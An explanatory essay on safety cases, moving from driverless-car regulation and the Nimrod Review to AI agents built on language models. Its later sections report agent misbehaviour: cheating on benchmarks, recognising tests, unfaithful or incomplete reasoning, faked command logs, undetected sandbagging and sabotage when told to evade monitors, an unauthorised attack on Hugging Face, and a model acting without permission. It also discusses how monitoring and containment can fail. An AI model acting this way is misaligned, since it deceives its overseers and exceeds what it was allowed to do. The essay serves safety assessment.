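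If the United States adopted the global regulation without changing its current system, companies would have to write safety cases, but the regulator might read them only after something had gone wrong. The safety cases would still be useful, because a company that has written down its assumptions can't later claim that nobody could have known what its argument depended on. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft regulation conflicts with existing federal standards and how it might affect innovation, so it is still unclear how much of it the country will adopt.

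### Where Britain and China differ

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement safety principles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, has separate sections on careful and competent behaviours and on the overall improvement in road safety.

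The second aim goes beyond the UN benchmark, which concerns the individual vehicle. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and have three injury crashes per million miles, or 300 in total. Driverless taxis then replace 20 million of those miles and add 30 million new ones, because some train passengers switch to taxis. Even if the taxis have half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, and so easily meet the UN benchmark, the total rises to 315, with 240 in ordinary cars and 75 in taxis. An authority would find this hard to assess from a manufacturer's safety case, because no manufacturer controls how many people switch from trains.

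China helped to write the global regulation. Its industry ministry says it is speeding up work on mandatory national standards, which will set more detailed technical requirements for levels 3 and 4 on SAE's scale, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*. A person in a level 3 car must take over when the system prompts them, while a level 4 car needs no such help within its operational design domain. The standards will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

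Detailed requirements are easier to enforce because two inspectors are more likely to reach the same result. They also give smaller companies a clearer target than "no unreasonable risk". However, a car can meet every listed requirement and still fail in a situation missing from the list, a weakness that the UN approach is meant to avoid. User training makes most sense at level 3, where safety depends partly on a person being ready to take over.

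### The Nimrod Review and the paperwork problem

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when fuel escaped during in-flight refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it about a year earlier, which should have identified this danger.

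The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined that safety case in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and so had treated the work largely as paperwork. When the manufacturer presented the work as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence in favour and explain away the rest. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. The objection applies strongly to driverless cars, because the company writes the argument, owns most of the data and loses money for every month of delay.

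Haddon-Cave kept the safety case but proposed calling it a "risk case", making it short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment write it instead of outside consultants. John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have since proposed that engineers search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each. For the braking car, someone would then have to ask what the radar ignores. Independent assessors can also search for defeaters, if they have enough time and access to do more than check that every section is complete.

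There is little evidence that any of these remedies prevents accidents. Serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of industries that use the remedies with those that do not, and the industries differ in many other ways. A related remedy is to calculate a number for the confidence in an argument, but the evidence on it is discouraging. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. They also found that supporters usually offered worked examples rather than experiments. The fall from 95 to 67 per cent in the radar example therefore only illustrates how a doubt spreads, and no authority should approve a car because such a figure exceeds a threshold.

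Audits under the UN framework could repeat the Nimrod problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed changes to the guidance, some of which would make the text on management systems less demanding. One would replace the expectation that companies actively develop competence through training with a sentence about the existence and upkeep of training plans. An auditor can confirm that a training plan exists without checking whether anyone has followed it. Another change would shorten "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". The stated purpose is to streamline the text, and the regulation itself would stay the same.

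Monitoring in service is the most promising remedy in the framework because it can prove a safety case wrong before anyone is hurt. According to the braking car's safety case, the detector will lose a pedestrian once in 100,000 miles, so a fleet that drives a million miles a week should produce about ten such losses a week. If the radar catches 30 in the first week, the predicted rate is almost certainly wrong, and the company has to correct its argument or take the cars off the road. However, the radar records only the people it detects. If it misses those who are standing still, the log will undercount the losses unless someone also reviews a sample of the camera recordings.

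## Agents built on language models

People give software agents almost any job a person can do on a computer, from booking travel to writing programs, whereas a driverless car does one job in conditions its makers can list. Most of these agents run on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model writes an action, such as a command or a search query. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next action.

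Suppose a company asks an agent built on a language model to find out why its billing program charges some customers twice. The agent can read the code, search the web, install tools and change the customer database. A safety case for this agent has the same parts as one for a car, but several are much harder for engineers to supply.

### Where the system ends

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that assurance normally starts by drawing a boundary between the system, which the designer controls, and its environment. The designer then states the operational design domain. Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that this method carries over to highly capable AI, because even these first steps raise unsolved scientific questions.

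For the billing agent, engineers would have to decide whether the system includes the tools it installs or other agents on the same servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and began to cooperate. A safety argument about a single agent would have omitted this cooperation, even if every claim in it was true.

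The company could narrow the domain by cutting the agent off from the web and giving it a copy of the database. This is often sensible, but an agent with fewer permissions can do less of the work people want from it.

Longer tasks are riskier, even when each step is fairly safe. If an agent does something unauthorised in one step out of 10,000, a 50-step task has a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a step, and a 1,000-step task has nearly a 10 per cent chance. The steps also aren't independent, because an agent that meets an obstacle may keep looking for a way round it. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a restriction, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of getting past it within 100 attempts.

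OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and started monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

The model inside an agent also changes every few months, and a newer one can be worse. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that it did so because version 6.1 was less honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, as the blogger thezvi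 relays in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Test results for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to how version 6.1 behaved.

### When the system recognises the test

Engineers can learn something about how a car will behave on the road from a track test with a dummy, because the car's software treats the dummy like a person as long as the two look similar enough to its sensors. Volkswagen's engineers had to write special code to make diesel cars detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and a scenario with an invented company and a conveniently unlocked database may resemble those tests more than real work.

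In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to the task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

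A simple formula shows how large the error can be. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, s its rate of misbehaviour in those, and u its rate in the others. The tests then measure

rs + (1 − r)u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests. In real use, where it seldom has reason to suspect a test, its rate of misbehaviour is close to 5 per cent. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. If an update raises recognition to 96 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent, although the rate in real use stays close to 5 per cent.

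Test runs without misbehaviour are weaker evidence about real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Three thousand such runs would normally support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of misbehaviour, at 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 80 per cent of them as tests, only the other 600 bear on real use, and they support a limit of one in 200. Testers can count the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may recognise a test without writing so, so this count is at best a lower limit on the number it recognised.

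METR, a research nonprofit that tests the most capable models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and also found that it was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt. METR (2026) took some comfort from this because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. A future model with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testers can't settle this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

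Developers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI did this for Astra by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Tests based on real tasks don't need an invented company or a convenient temptation to misbehave, but an agent can still recognise a test from a simulated database or website.

### One model, three scores

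METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, and the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR expanded its set of software tasks to 228 for the current version, introduced in January 2026, and 31 of these take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it treated the cheating attempts.

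| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results |

The longest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the shortest is about the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

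The scores differ so much because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 properly, cheats on 6 and fails 8. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if those attempts are left out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50 per cent, so the model's time horizon can be longer or shorter than these tasks depending on how testers count the cheating.

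Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model does the task as intended, which is what the company with the billing problem needs to know. But it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

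All three results also depend on how well testers detect cheating. A missed cheat counts as a success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public against relying on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

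To interpret the score, testers had to find out how the model got each result. Testers can often learn this from a log of the model's actions, but its written reasoning, if accurate, can make cheating much easier to spot.

### The hint experiment

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It looks like an ideal explanation because an engineer can read it without special tools, it covers every step of a long task, and it exists before the action, so a monitor can use it to stop the agent. The model also draws on this text to produce its answer, which is not true of a post hoc explanation.

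But training usually rewards the model for a good final result, and a text can help to produce that result without reporting everything that influenced it. Researchers test this by planting a known influence, much as they plant faults to test other explanation methods:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
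3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether its reasoning mentions that the hint affected the answer.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions, and to each of the two remaining options on 10. About 10 of the 200 switches were probably accidental, which leaves 190 due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 cases, the rate of disclosure is 50 out of 190, or 26 per cent.

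In Anthropic's version of the experiment, published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

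These results show that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer, but not that three quarters of all reasoning is false. A hint gives the answer away, so the model hardly needs written reasoning to use it, whereas planning 50 changes to a billing program probably does require some. Both models are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting result for a certifier is that the absence of a bad reason from a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model had none.

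### What a monitor needs

A monitor can benefit from reasoning that is incomplete or partly wrong. Suppose the billing agent writes that it will delete a table of old payments to save space, when it is really deleting records that make one of its tests fail. The stated reason is false, but the mention of deletion is enough for a monitor to stop the agent and call a person. Conversely, the statement "I will now run the clean-up script" may be faithful and still give the monitor no reason to act.

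OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Testers can measure this without determining what caused each action, by collecting runs in which they know the model misbehaved and counting how many the monitor catches.

Astra is worse than Sol by this measure. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

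The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent and calls this an improvement. The change helps users who want the reasoning in a certain style, but a model that can follow instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning could also leave out what a monitor looks for.

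OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both can be true, because those tests measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. However, part of the evidence that Astra misbehaves less comes from monitoring. In the simulation with Codex tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 runs and the monitor catches 90. Astra would get 45 flags if it misbehaved in 50 runs and the monitor still caught 90 per cent, but also if it misbehaved in 100 and the monitor caught only 45 per cent. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI needs to measure the monitor's detection rate on such tasks separately.

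Astra's design may be partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to work towards an industry standard on monitorability. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

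Training can also make a model harder to monitor, whatever the system's design. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or merely stop mentioning it, and the training reward is the same in both cases. METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. The policy rules out an easy way to make the reasoning look better, but it keeps the record of that reasoning more useful.

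### A finding about motive

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

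Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than the more obvious one of stealing the answers to their test. "Motive" here means the goal that best accounts for what the agents wrote and did, and doesn't require that they have feelings or desires.

| Evidence | Fits stealing answers | Fits learning about the scorer |
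|---|---|---|
| Agents looked for records of other test runs | Well | Well |
| They already had a way to produce the expected answers | Poorly | Well |
| They wrote that the scorer would check how they had got them | Poorly | Well |
| Some risked failing their own task to send others information about the scorer | Poorly | Well |

The third row depends on what the agents wrote. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack. Without the agents' reasoning and messages, an investigator would have struggled to explain why they went to so much effort. The fourth row best supports the written reasoning, because the agents acted on it even though this made their own results worse.

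The finding helps identify what to fix. The investigation points to tasks that the agents could not complete, whereas OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answers if the agents had wanted them. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets may be impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks had a strong incentive to look for a way to fool the scorer. Removing those tasks would not correct another problem shown in the agents' reasoning: agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly out of a general tendency to help the others.

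The transcripts are limited as evidence for several reasons. Many run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If each were one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 200 words a minute would need about 40 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

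About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries for commands the agents had run, although all those the investigators found were small experiments. The agents showed little interest in faking their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators suspect that the agents may not have cared who read their chains of thought because OpenAI had avoided training on them. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not expect it to count against them, and investigators can't assume the same of future models.

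Nobody could run the main model again either, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The most direct test of the finding about motive would have been to give the model solvable tasks, or tell it that nobody would check its transcript, and see whether it still joined an attack. After Uber's crash in Tempe, engineers could at least simulate the same situation with different software.

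The agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's report of METR's proposals, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about this report, but a developer that chooses the scope of a future report can exclude awkward questions from it.

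### A safety case before training

OpenAI says the main model in the attack was a research model that it did not intend for production, so a rule requiring a safety case only before release would not have covered it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

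This moves the safety case to an earlier stage than usual. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of AI safety cases used a definition that refers to "a given application in a given environment", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety cases to deployment. A training run has no users, and the model it will produce doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The argument has to show instead that a model with unknown tendencies can do little harm while it learns.

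A safety case might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it tries to escape, and that staff can stop the run in time. By November, OpenAI reported that it had added safety cases to its process and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on the model's good behaviour. These safeguards may fail together, as backup software does, if a model that is good at escaping is also good at hiding it.

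OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed industry-wide limits on capability, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would turn on whether they can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, perplexity is

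exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. To compare models, companies would have to calculate perplexity on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Perplexity could then help to decide when a model has reached a limit, but it isn't a test of whether the safeguards work, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how much people can learn from their reasoning.

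### What outside critics make of it

The blogger thezvi doubts whether OpenAI's September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if the company carried it out in full. The British AI Security Institute agrees with the proposal's starting point in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), though it doesn't assess the proposal itself. The institute finds that capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. It wants to help the industry agree on best practice rather than impose requirements.

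Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against controlling the pace of AI progress by letting outside auditors halt a company until its safety case convinces them. The first main objection is that blocking dangerous releases leaves other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research, and may come too late. The second is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval.

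OpenAI's proposal partly meets the first objection by starting at training, though theft remains a danger. The second objection is more serious. The Nimrod engineers were working with a known type of aircraft that had flown for decades, and the paperwork still obscured a fatal danger. A safety case for a frontier model would have less knowledge behind it and more money depending on approval. But the objection applies mostly to using a safety case as permission to proceed. A company that has to write down why it trusts its isolation also gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, and the case may then fail and the run not go ahead.

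### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research might supply part of the missing evidence. It studies a model's activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to each word, and so doesn't depend on what the model writes. The simplest tool is an activation classifier, which can be as plain as a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that, for example, deceptive runs score higher than honest ones. A monitor raises an alarm when a run's score exceeds a chosen threshold.

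A classifier of this kind can support a narrow claim, such as that it catches a stated share of a known kind of deception. Developers can measure that share with planted cases. The main weakness is a shortage of realistic examples. Researchers have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving them without being told to, so they usually have to instruct it to deceive, and the activations may differ when there is no such instruction. Developers would also have to avoid training the model against the classifier, for the same reason they avoid training against the chain of thought.

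A safety case for a highly capable agent has to support a much broader claim, that the model has no dangerous tendencies that its tests failed to reveal. No classifier can establish this, because each one detects only what it was trained to detect. Methods that describe a model's internal features in more general terms could help in principle, but when SHAP, an established method, was tested on 116 such features, it predicted the effects of changing them poorly. OpenAI similarly says Astra's results underscore the importance of developing ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Until researchers have such methods and have measured how often they miss planted faults, developers can use interpretability to decide which runs to investigate, but a claim that an agent is safe has to rest mainly on restricting what it can access.
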